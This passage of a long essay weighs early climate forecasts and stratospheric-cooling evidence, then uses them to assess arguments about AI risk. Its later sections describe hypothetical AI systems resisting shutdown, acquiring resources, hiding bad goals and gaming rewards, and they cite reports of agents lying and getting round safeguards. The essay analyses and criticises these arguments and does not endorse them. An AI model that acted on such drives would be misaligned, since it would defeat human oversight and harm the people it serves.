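Clouds are a harder problem because they both cool and warm the planet. Low clouds mainly reflect sunlight, while high clouds also hold back a lot of infrared radiation. Warming could change their amount, height and thickness, and the net effect is a small difference between large flows of energy. Clouds reflect about 47 watts per square metre of sunlight. The IPCC's central figures for forcing and feedback give a sensitivity of 3.93 / 1.16, or 3.4 °C. Suppose that clouds reflect 0.3 watts less per degree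 than those figures assume, a change of well under 1% in their reflection:

3.93 / (1.16 − 0.3) ≈ 4.6 °C

If they reflect 0.3 watts more, the sensitivity is 2.7 °C. An error of the same size raises the sensitivity by 1.2 °C in one direction but lowers it by only 0.7 °C in the other, so high values are harder to rule out than low ones. The calculation also shows that Möller was partly right about 1% more cloud. Small changes in clouds can matter as much as the carbon dioxide, but they could increase the warming as well as cancel it.

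Cai and colleagues try to avoid simulating each feedback. They start from the average state of the atmosphere between 1980 and 2000, calculate how energy passes between its layers, and get a sensitivity of 3.02 °C. But they estimate the effects of water vapour, clouds and ice together, from how much downward infrared radiation adds to the sunlight the ground absorbs. This does not show how clouds will change as the planet warms, so the method cannot yet settle the largest uncertainty.

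## Make predictions that can fail, then look for the effect

In 1956 Gilbert Plass proposed a test of the carbon dioxide theory. He wrote that if the gas had clearly increased by the end of the century and temperatures had kept rising throughout the world, it would be "firmly established" that carbon dioxide was an important cause of climate change (quoted in IPCC 2007). Either part of the prediction could have turned out false. But even if both came true, that would have proved less than Plass thought, because a brighter Sun or slow natural variation in the climate could also have warmed the world while carbon dioxide happened to increase.

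A better test is to look for a fingerprint, a pattern of change that one cause would produce and rival causes would not. Manabe and Wetherald found one in 1967. When they doubled the carbon dioxide in their model, the ground and the lower air warmed, but the stratosphere, from roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, cooled. Nobody then had long enough temperature records from those heights to check this.

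### Why carbon dioxide cools the upper air

Little rising air reaches the stratosphere, so the temperature there depends mostly on radiation. Ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, and carbon dioxide cools it by emitting infrared radiation to space. With more carbon dioxide, the air emits more infrared at the same temperature, while the ozone absorbs about as much sunlight as before. The air therefore loses more energy than it gains, and cools until the two balance again. In the troposphere, the added carbon dioxide raises the emission level and reduces the planet's heat loss, so the ground and the air above it warm together.

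A brighter Sun would deliver more energy to the ozone and to the ground, warming both the stratosphere and the air below it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), a diagram of the 1967 results, makes this comparison and concludes that Manabe "confirmed" carbon dioxide as the cause. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the model produced a prediction that only measurements of the real stratosphere could confirm.

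Climate models agreed for decades on how much the stratosphere should cool before anyone could explain the amount simply. Cohen, Pincus and Polvani (2026), in *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide*, explain it by the range of wavelengths at which air at a given height can cool to space. Where carbon dioxide absorbs very strongly, the gas overhead blocks the radiation from escaping. Where it absorbs very weakly, the air hardly radiates at all. Only the wavelengths in between cool the air effectively, and Cohen and colleagues call their total width the Goldilocks width, l. Near the top of the stratosphere, doubling carbon dioxide raises the natural logarithm of l by about 0.3, which means that l grows by about a third. The resulting change in temperature is

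ΔT ≈ −η × (Δ ln l / α) × T = −0.4 × (0.3 / 4) × 260 K ≈ −8 K

Here T is the temperature at that height, and α, about 4, is the percentage by which carbon dioxide's emission falls when the temperature (in kelvin) falls by 1%. If carbon dioxide were the only gas giving off heat there, the air would have to cool by about 20 degrees. But ozone and water vapour also radiate less as the air cools, which offsets part of the extra loss. The factor η, about 0.4, accounts for this and reduces the cooling to 8 degrees.

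Near the bottom of the stratosphere, carbon dioxide radiates to space mainly from the edges of its absorption band, and the Goldilocks width hardly changes when the gas increases. The theory therefore predicts almost no cooling at the bottom and the most at the top, as the models do. It also implies that stratospheric cooling depends on the shape of carbon dioxide's spectrum. A greenhouse gas with a different spectrum could warm parts of the stratosphere, so the cooling is more specific evidence of carbon dioxide's effect than the usual explanation suggests.

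A colder stratosphere radiates less to space, which increases the radiative forcing from added carbon dioxide by about 50%. Evidence that models get the stratosphere's cooling right therefore also supports their forecasts of warming at the surface.

### What satellites found, and the part played by ozone

Satellites have measured temperatures in the stratosphere since the late 1970s. Between 1980 and 2014, carbon dioxide rose from 339 to 399 parts per million. Each doubling has about the same effect, so this rise counts as a little under a quarter of a doubling. At 8 °C per doubling, the top of the stratosphere should have cooled by about 1.9 °C. Cohen and colleagues ran a one-column model at both concentrations and broadly reproduced the observed trends at different heights. In *Stratospheric cooling explained*, Jeevanjee (2026) scaled the satellite trends up to a full doubling and found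 that they agree well with the curve Manabe and Wetherald published 59 years earlier.

The evidence took a long time to become this clear because industrial chemicals were destroying ozone over the same decades. With less ozone, the stratosphere absorbs less sunlight and cools. In the lower stratosphere, this effect is larger than that of carbon dioxide. The cooling there fitted the 1967 prediction, but it would probably have happened without any increase in carbon dioxide. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) date the human effect on ozone to the decade of the prediction, so the two causes have overlapped for as long as anyone has been looking for the predicted cooling.

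The two causes are easier to separate in the upper stratosphere, where ozone loss matters less and carbon dioxide matters more. Jeevanjee writes that scientists can now clearly attribute the cooling at those heights to carbon dioxide. Cooling in the lower stratosphere slowed early this century, when the ozone layer was beginning to recover. A recent US Department of Energy report disputed that the fingerprint appears in the measurements. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) replies that it is identifiable with high confidence in satellite data and that climate models can reproduce the slowdown. The lower stratosphere alone would leave some reason for doubt, but the cooling higher up is hard to explain without carbon dioxide.

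### Measuring the radiation itself

Greenhouse theory predicts that added carbon dioxide first changes the infrared radiation leaving the planet and reaching the ground, which later affects temperatures. Scientists have measured both changes in radiation.

*Increases in greenhouse forcing inferred from the outgoing longwave radiation spectra* (Harries, Brindley and colleagues, 2001) compares measurements of the Earth's outgoing radiation at different wavelengths from two satellites. The American satellite Nimbus 4 recorded these spectra from April 1970 to January 1971, and the Japanese satellite ADEOS recorded them for about nine months from October 1996. The comparison used clear-sky measurements over the oceans from April to June in both periods. The ADEOS instrument distinguished wavelengths more finely, so Harries and colleagues blurred its spectra to match those from Nimbus 4.

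Harries and colleagues expressed the radiation at each wavelength as the temperature of an ideal radiator that would give off the same amount. If a gas increases and its radiation escapes from higher, colder air, this temperature should fall at the wavelengths the gas absorbs. It fell between about 13.5 and 14.1 microns, at the edge of the carbon dioxide band, and fell sharply at 7.7 microns, where methane absorbs. Smaller changes appeared where the chlorofluorocarbons, which are industrial gases, absorb. The researchers also calculated the expected change from the known increases in each gas and from separate weather data, without using the satellite spectra. The calculated and observed changes agreed closely.

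The samples were small. After removing cloudy scenes, Harries and colleagues had 28 spectra from 1970 and 213 from 1997 for the central Pacific, and 529 and 4,061 for most of the globe. Averaging reduced the random error to about 0.06 °C in the Pacific comparison, but the calibration of the two instruments could have differed by about half a degree or more. Such an error would vary slowly across the spectrum, so it could shift the whole spectrum up or down but could hardly produce sharp dips at the wavelengths of particular gases. Leftover ice cloud had probably affected the background too. The dips are therefore much better evidence than the overall level. The IPCC accepted them as experimental evidence of a stronger greenhouse effect, but noted that such observations do not measure radiative forcing itself, because the air's temperature and moisture also differed between the two dates.

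A later comparison, *On the detection of robust multi-decadal changes*, adds a third satellite, from 2012, and includes cloudy skies. Between 1970 and 2012 the temperature fell most, by 5.5 °C, at the centre of the methane band. It rose by up to 2 °C between 10 and 12.5 microns, where the gases let most radiation from the ground and clouds through.

Feldman, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Observational determination of surface radiative forcing by CO2 from 2000 to 2010*, thought short records, instrument uncertainty and clouds weakened the comparison of the first two satellites. They instead measured the radiation coming down to the ground, using the same type of instrument for eleven years at one site in the US Southern Great Plains and another in northern Alaska. Carbon dioxide rose by 22 parts per million over that time.

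Carbon dioxide's effect was hard to see directly, because changes in temperature and water vapour altered the radiation much more. Feldman and colleagues used weather balloons to measure both. They then calculated the spectrum the instrument would have recorded under the same conditions if carbon dioxide had stayed at 370 parts per million, and subtracted it from the measured spectrum. The difference grew only at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. A drifting instrument or an error in the humidity measurements would have left trends at other wavelengths too.

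At both sites the extra radiation grew by 0.2 watts per square metre per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.06 on the plains and 0.07 in Alaska. On the plains it also rose and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 watts with the seasons, as plants took carbon dioxide out of the air in spring and returned it in autumn. The standard formula for forcing gives 5.35 × ln(392/370), or about 0.3 watts, for the same increase in carbon dioxide. The increase at the ground should be somewhat lower, because the formula applies to the top of the troposphere.

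The satellite and ground measurements confirm the radiation part of the theory outside the laboratory and refute Ångström's claim that more carbon dioxide would change nothing. They provide little information about how much the Earth will warm, which depends on the feedbacks.

### Humidity in a changing climate

The largest of those feedbacks, from water vapour, depends on relative humidity staying nearly constant, as Manabe and Wetherald assumed. Jeevanjee and colleagues list later observations that support this assumption better than the seasonal evidence did in 1967, including the aftermath of a volcanic eruption and long-term trends in the tropics.

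The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put a haze of droplets into the stratosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree. Satellites recorded a drop in water vapour as the air cooled, by about the amount that constant relative humidity implies. Unlike the seasons, the eruption tested the water vapour feedback on the whole planet at once. The tropical trends are more useful here, though, because they come from a warming climate, while the eruption tested the response to cooling.

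### Callendar's thermometers and the pause that followed

Callendar was the first to show that the land had warmed. For his 1938 paper he collected temperatures from about 200 weather stations and calculated by hand an average rise of 0.005 °C a year over the previous half century. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) found that his figures agree closely with modern ones.

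Callendar was less successful in showing the cause. By his own calculation, carbon dioxide was warming the Earth by 0.003 °C a year, which could account for at most three-fifths of the warming he had measured. Climate scientists now use "detection" to mean showing that an observed change is larger than natural variation would produce. Callendar could not do that because he had no good estimate of how much temperatures vary naturally. In 1947 the Swedish geographer Hans Ahlmann reported that part of the Arctic had warmed by 1.3 °C since the nineteenth century. According to the IPCC, he mistakenly believed that greenhouse gases could explain all of it.

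From about 1940 to 1970, the global average temperature stopped rising and fell slightly, even though people were burning more coal and oil than ever. The northern parts of the world cooled by about half a degree. Anyone judging Plass's test in 1970 would have had to say that the temperature half was failing.

Climate scientists now attribute much of the pause to sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and come largely from burning the same fuels. This explanation became established long after the pause had begun, which is a reason for some suspicion. But scientists can measure how much sunlight such particles reflect without using the temperature record, so they did not have to invent the effect to save the theory.

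The prediction that carbon dioxide would build up was doing better. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess explained that the oceans would not quickly absorb everything people emitted, because surface water takes up carbon dioxide quickly but needs many centuries to mix with the deep ocean. The next year the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and cities. His first readings were around 315 parts per million. Within a few years they showed a yearly cycle caused by plants and a steady rise from one year to the next. By 2000 the concentration had reached about 370.

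Keeling's measurements showed that carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere. They could not show that it was warming the Earth, and temperature measurements in the 1960s and 1970s provided little evidence that it was.

### A forecast of when the signal would appear

In 1981 James Hansen and six colleagues at NASA wrote that the theory was hard to accept mainly because no one had observed warming that matched the rise in carbon dioxide. Over any ten years in the previous century, the global temperature had typically varied by about 0.1 °C (one standard deviation). They calculated that warming from carbon dioxide would exceed one standard deviation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s, barring an unusual run of volcanic eruptions. They estimated that exceeding one would justify about 85% confidence in the theory, and exceeding two about 98%.

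This was a good test because it gave dates, but it was limited. Hansen and his colleagues said the dates would be the same for any climate sensitivity from 1.4 to 5.6 °C, so warming on schedule would show that carbon dioxide had a substantial effect, but not whether the effect was moderate or severe.

The predicted warming arrived, and the IPCC became more confident over time that people were causing it. *On human fingerprints of climate change*, a set of conference slides by Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), quotes its successive reports. In 1990 the IPCC considered unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more". In 1995 it concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". It later found it "very likely" and then "extremely likely" that people had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 it called human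 influence on the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land unequivocal.

The 1995 judgement came only five years after the 1990 one but did not contradict it, because the balance of evidence is a much lower standard than unequivocal detection. Still, 1995 is the usual date given for the detection of human-caused warming, and it falls in the decade that Hansen and his colleagues had named.

### How early a signal could have been found

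Detection also depends on where people look. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked when scientists could have detected a human effect if they had had modern instruments in 1860. They searched for the fingerprint of human influence in nine climate models' simulations of the past, assuming accurate temperature measurements of the whole atmosphere. They found that scientists could have identified the cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere with high confidence by about 1885, or by 1894 with good measurements only from the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere.

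Carbon dioxide had increased very little by then. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* puts the rise from 1860 to 1899 at 10 parts per million. At 8 °C of cooling per doubling of carbon dioxide, that rise would have cooled the top of the stratosphere by about 0.4 °C. This small change would have been detectable because natural variation there is small and has a different pattern. In the same study, warming in the troposphere, where natural changes look more like the human-caused one, becomes detectable only in the second half of the twentieth century.

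The dates depend on the models being right about both the signal and the natural variation. Santer and colleagues compared the models with observations and found no errors large enough to change their main result, but there are no stratospheric measurements from 1885 to check the models against. Nobody in 1885 knew that the stratosphere existed or that carbon dioxide should cool it. The study does establish that a harmful trend can be under way, and measurable in principle, long before it is visible in the quantity that people care about.

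### Was the theory a century ahead?

Whether scientists understood global warming a century before they observed it, as people often say, depends on which discovery and which observation mark the start and end of that period.

| Start | End | Years between | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859: Tyndall begins measuring gases | 1938: Callendar shows that the land has warmed | 79 | Knowing which gases absorb infrared radiation |
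| 1859: Tyndall begins measuring gases | 1995: the IPCC finds a discernible human influence | 136 | Knowing which gases absorb infrared radiation |
| 1896: Arrhenius publishes his calculation | 1995: the IPCC finds a discernible human influence | 99 | An estimate of the warming |
| 1967: Manabe and Wetherald publish theirs | 1995: the IPCC finds a discernible human influence | 28 | A physically sound estimate of the warming |

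Only the interval from 1896 to 1995 is close to a century. Arrhenius published a figure for the warming about a hundred years before others detected it, but that does not show that scientists knew the warming was coming. His figure was about right because large errors cancelled, and most experts rejected his theory for roughly half of those 99 years. As late as 1963, Möller called the theory very questionable.

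The 136 years from Tyndall are long enough, but they begin with a measurement of how gases absorb heat in a tube. Santer and colleagues write that the physics of carbon dioxide's heat-trapping properties dates from the mid-nineteenth century. That is fair, but Tyndall had no figure for the warming and was not thinking about human emissions. The 79 years from Tyndall to Callendar end with warming that Callendar had observed but could not confidently attribute to people.

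The 28 years after 1967 are the most relevant period for someone deciding whether to trust a warning that rests on theory. By 1967 the calculation had met the main physical constraints and answered the strongest objection, but the effect could not yet be distinguished from natural variation. Under a stricter standard of detection, the IPCC's "unequivocal" of 2021, the interval is 54 years.

### How the early forecasts turned out

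A forecast of future temperatures combines physics with a guess about how much people will emit, and either part can be wrong. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two. They collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They then compared the amount of warming for a given forcing, using

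implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature over the period, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and 3.7 is the forcing in watts per square metre from doubled carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85 °C. This is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans take a long time to warm fully. Dividing by the forcing removes most of the error from a wrong guess about emissions.

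Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, while four projected too much and three too little. Fourteen of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming for a given forcing. A projection counted as consistent if its difference from observations could have been zero, given the uncertainties at the 95% level, which is a lenient standard when the record is short or noisy.

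Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no change at all. These are some of their central estimates:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| J. Murray Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Wallace Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
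| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, first scenario | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The best known of these is Scenario B, which Hansen and his colleagues called perhaps the most plausible of their three in 1988, the year he testified to the US Congress. Its projected warming was about 54% too high. Most criticism of early climate models concerns this forecast and others like it. But the forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because methane and some industrial gases increased less than the scenario assumed. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming for a given forcing. A further 7% or so probably comes from comparing models that give air temperatures everywhere with observations that use water temperatures at sea. The remainder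 is within the uncertainty, though it suggests the model may have been somewhat too sensitive.

Correcting for forcing can count against a forecast as well as in its favor. Mitchell's 1970 forecast was close to the observed temperatures, but it failed on warming for a given forcing. Several other forecasts of the early 1970s shared two faults with it, in milder form. They assumed that the Earth responds at once to a change in forcing, ignoring the heat that the oceans take up, which gave too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little. The temperatures came out about right because the faults offset each other, as they had for Arrhenius.

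Forecasters did worse on emissions than on physics. Most of them overestimated how much carbon dioxide the air would contain, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

The low forecasts failed too. In 1971, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider used a model with an unusually low climate sensitivity, and their projection had the worst temperature score of the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues evaluated. Sherwood Idso, whose forecast was not among the 17, estimated in 1980 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by at most 0.26 °C. Carbon dioxide has so far produced about 62% of the forcing from a doubling, so by Idso's estimate it should have caused no more than about 0.16 °C of warming. Observed warming had reached 1.39 °C by 2025, and other greenhouse gases cannot account for a gap of that size.

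## Set out the argument for instrumental convergence link by link

People who worry about AI sometimes cite Arrhenius as a precedent. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that he estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. The essayist compares science to a court, which ignores some good evidence because strict rules work better overall. The essayist wants to keep science's strict rules, because looser ones seem more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI policy, but also thinks AI is changing so fast that keeping them has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

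Sceptics reply that Arrhenius was doing ordinary physics when he worked out how a gas affects temperature. They argue that predicting what a future technology will do is a different task, and that Arrhenius's success in physics is no evidence that anyone can do it.

Both sides simplify the history. Arrhenius's figure was roughly right because large errors cancelled, so nobody in 1896 had good grounds for trusting it. Scientists spent much of the next eighty years checking it, although they wasted some of that time by ignoring the better measurements of 1905. People also remember Arrhenius because the warming came, whereas nobody treats his colleague Högbom's theory that the ice ages came from a shift in the Earth's poles as an early warning that should have been heeded.

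The sceptics leave out that a warning about coal required a forecast of how much people would burn. Arrhenius made one, and it was far too low. The AI argument also relies on a forecast, in this case of what people will build, and combines it with a claim about how systems with goals behave. Its defenders think that claim is close to a law.

### Why having a goal might be enough

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave one of the first full versions of the argument. He predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

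His example in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Extra computing power would help it play, so it also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, even if nobody programmed it to be greedy.

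Much of the argument follows from the definition. If a system always takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and staying on makes success more likely, then it will act to stay on. It is uncertain whether real systems fit the definition.

Omohundro argued that capable systems would come to behave as if they were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

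Bostrom is less sure that inconsistent agents have much reason to change. An agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent, and becoming consistent takes effort. Tarsney assumes in his model that agents maximise expected utility, but he too doubts that the threat of exploitation would make them do so.

Bostrom also added what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, people can't count on a clever enough machine to realise that chess isn't worth hurting anyone for. He listed five things that most agents would find useful:

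- staying in existence
- keeping their present final goals
- reasoning better
- improving their technology
- acquiring resources

An agent has a reason to keep its goals because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can make copies of itself, keeping its goals matters even more than survival. He concludes that a superintelligent system whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

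He also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. One with reliable advisers might not need to become more intelligent. An agent with no easy way to gather resources, or with rivals as strong as itself, might not benefit from gathering more. The case for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that has advanced technology and no serious rivals.

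### What the coffee robot proves

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, defended the argument in a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal plan is to press the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

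His main opponents were Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. A little algebra shows where they disagreed. Let V be the value the robot places on getting the coffee, and c the weight it gives to harming the person. Let p be the chance that the person switches it off if it leaves the button alone, and q the chance that someone stops it if it presses. Leaving the button alone is worth V(1 − p) and pressing it is worth V(1 − q) − c, so the robot presses if

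V(p − q) > c

In Russell's example, q and c are both zero, so any p above zero is enough. Zador's objection was mostly about q. He argued that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough for retaliation not to matter would have other ways to protect itself. LeCun's objection was about c. He thought only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes.

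Russell answered Zador that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. He was right, but his example gives no weight to people, so it shows little about a robot that gives them some. If p − q is 1%, any c above 0.01 restrains the robot when V is 1, but c has to be more than 10 when V is 1,000.

Defenders of the argument call what remains when c is not zero "instrumental pressure". *Instrumental pressure*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, describes a system that maximises paperclips but has a penalty for killing humans. The system would still gain paperclips by killing people for their matter, so the pressure to do so remains, but the penalty may outweigh it. The system may also look for ways to make the gain without incurring the penalty. A safeguard that covers most kinds of harm could therefore fail to prevent the kinds its designers forgot.

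LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to test whether there were 32, because each test would make it slightly more certain. But this works only if testing carries no penalty by the agent's own standards. Each test adds less certainty than the last, so even a small fixed penalty per test would eventually make it stop.

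Russell's best point in the exchange was that social media companies had built systems to maximise clicks, which turned out to be the wrong goal. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system and then had to change it. The example also supports LeCun, since people noticed the mistake and corrected it. They disagree about whether people could still correct a system capable enough to resist.

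In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell says resetting a bad goal works "when machines are stupid". He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because it might be about to do something they would dislike. On this view, the danger comes from a fixed goal that the machine treats as complete. This is a narrower claim than saying that any goal would lead a machine to resist being switched off.

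### Six premises on the way to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the wider argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each one assumes that those before it are true. In simpler words, they are:

1. People become able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and beat the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion.
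2. People have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that sometimes would but still look good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in ways nobody intended, causing damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
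6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith distinguishes this danger from ordinary accidents. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The first two premises were more open to doubt in 2021 than they are now. Planned Obsolescence describes earlier debates about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human in the loop. Developers have since done all three. The later premises are still in dispute.

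Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get an overall probability of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He called the first figure "highly-unstable". A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, later considered the same premises and put the overall probability at 1%. They gave the fifth premise 5%, whereas he had given it 40%. One would expect estimates of a premise to differ this much when nobody has measured anything that bears on it directly.

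### Useful, pursued, pursued at any cost

The third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad divides into three increasingly strong claims. The first is that power is useful for many goals (Goal Realization), the second is that many agents would pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and the third is that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). He thinks the argument needs the third claim, but that many of its defenders argue only for the first.

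Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob shows why the first claim cannot support the others. He hopes to receive his salary every month, and money from a robbery would be just as useful to him. The other things he cares about, rather than the money's usefulness, explain why he pursues only the salary.

Getting from the first claim to the second therefore requires evidence about how agents with several goals act. Getting to the third also requires evidence that these agents care very little about the people in their way. In the coffee example, p and q determine whether pressing the button would be useful, but the robot's choice also depends on V and c.

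A defender can answer that Thorstad has human scruples and that an AI system may have none. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a system is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one. In 2012, Bostrom did write that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cared only about the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. But that was before developers began training systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

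Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be stronger than the argument requires. It concerns a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If people run very many systems, even a rare tendency to seek power could make that premise true. It might not make the fifth premise true, because other people and systems could resist.

### How a system could end up with the wrong goal

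The next step in the argument is a reason to expect that developers will build systems with badly wrong goals. Researchers describe two main ways this can happen.

In reward misspecification, developers reward something that only stands in for what they want. Thorstad takes an example from a 2020 article by Google DeepMind researchers. A system was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick. It learned to raise its score by turning the red brick instead of stacking it. Russell imagines the same kind of mistake in a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

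In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. In 2022, researchers reported training an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. Each chest required a key, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake could still do well. When the researchers put the agent in places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

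These experiments showed that training can give a system a goal its designers did not intend, and that correcting the reward does not always prevent this. But both systems were very simple, and neither understood what its designers wanted.

Newer systems do have some understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems with this much understanding are far less likely to take a badly worded goal literally, and that broader training leaves fewer situations in which a learned goal can go wrong.

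His conversation showed what the model would write when asked, which may differ from what it would do during a task. Planned Obsolescence reports thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete their tasks. At least some of those agents could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong. A system with better understanding is less likely to misread its instructions, but it may still fail to act on what it understands. A later section covers experiments on current models that test this more directly.

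### Are the examples too mild?

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape notice, but objects that no known example is nearly as severe as the argument requires. To be dangerous enough, a system would have to give far too little weight to humans losing power (in the coffee example, c would be too small) or value its own goal so highly that it outweighed even that loss (V would be too large). He sees no evidence of either in a robot that turns a brick or an agent that hoards keys.

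The best reply is that the harm a mistake causes depends partly on how powerful the system is. The agent in the game ignored the chests completely, which was harmless because the game contained nothing worth protecting. A far more capable system that ignored human interests as completely could do enormous damage. So the small harm in these examples is weak evidence of how bad the underlying error was.

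Tarsney adds that, before a new agent is released, it is hard to be very confident that training has removed a tendency most goals would produce. The agent's intelligence does not show that the tendency is gone, because an intelligent agent could have many different final goals. Thorstad himself notes that an agent with bad goals might have a reason to hide them.

This reply shows that mild examples are weak evidence of safety, but it gives no positive reason to expect severe misalignment. Tarsney says he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because alignment may not be a hard problem. And if weak systems can't do serious harm and strong ones may hide their goals, almost any observation would fit the argument, so its defenders need to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

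As systems become more capable, Thorstad expects their errors about goals to become rarer and smaller, while his opponents fear that the damage from each remaining error will grow faster than the errors diminish.

### What researchers would have to measure

To replace these guesses with an estimate of the danger, researchers would need to know:

- how consistently a system pursues the same outcome in different situations, and so how well the idea of an agent with a goal describes it
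- how open-ended its goals are, since a robot that has delivered its coffee has little reason to go on protecting itself
- how much gaining power would improve its chances compared with cooperating, after allowing for the risk that people would stop it
- how strongly it weighs human interests against its task, and whether that weight stays the same in unfamiliar situations and when the task matters more
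- how often training produces seriously wrong goals, and whether this happens more or less often as systems become more capable
- how often people would notice a wrong goal while they could still correct it
- how likely an attempt to take power would be to succeed against people and other AI systems

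## Check what the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to settle part of the argument about AI risk with mathematics. They describe an agent in a simplified world and prove that, for most goals it could have, its best plan keeps options open or avoids shutdown. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute what they imply about the systems people build.

### An agent in a small world

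*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known power-seeking theorems. Its model of an agent is a Markov decision process, which is standard in AI research. The model has a finite number of states (the situations the agent can be in) and actions that move the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

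The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. An agent with γ close to 1 weights rewards at all future steps almost equally.

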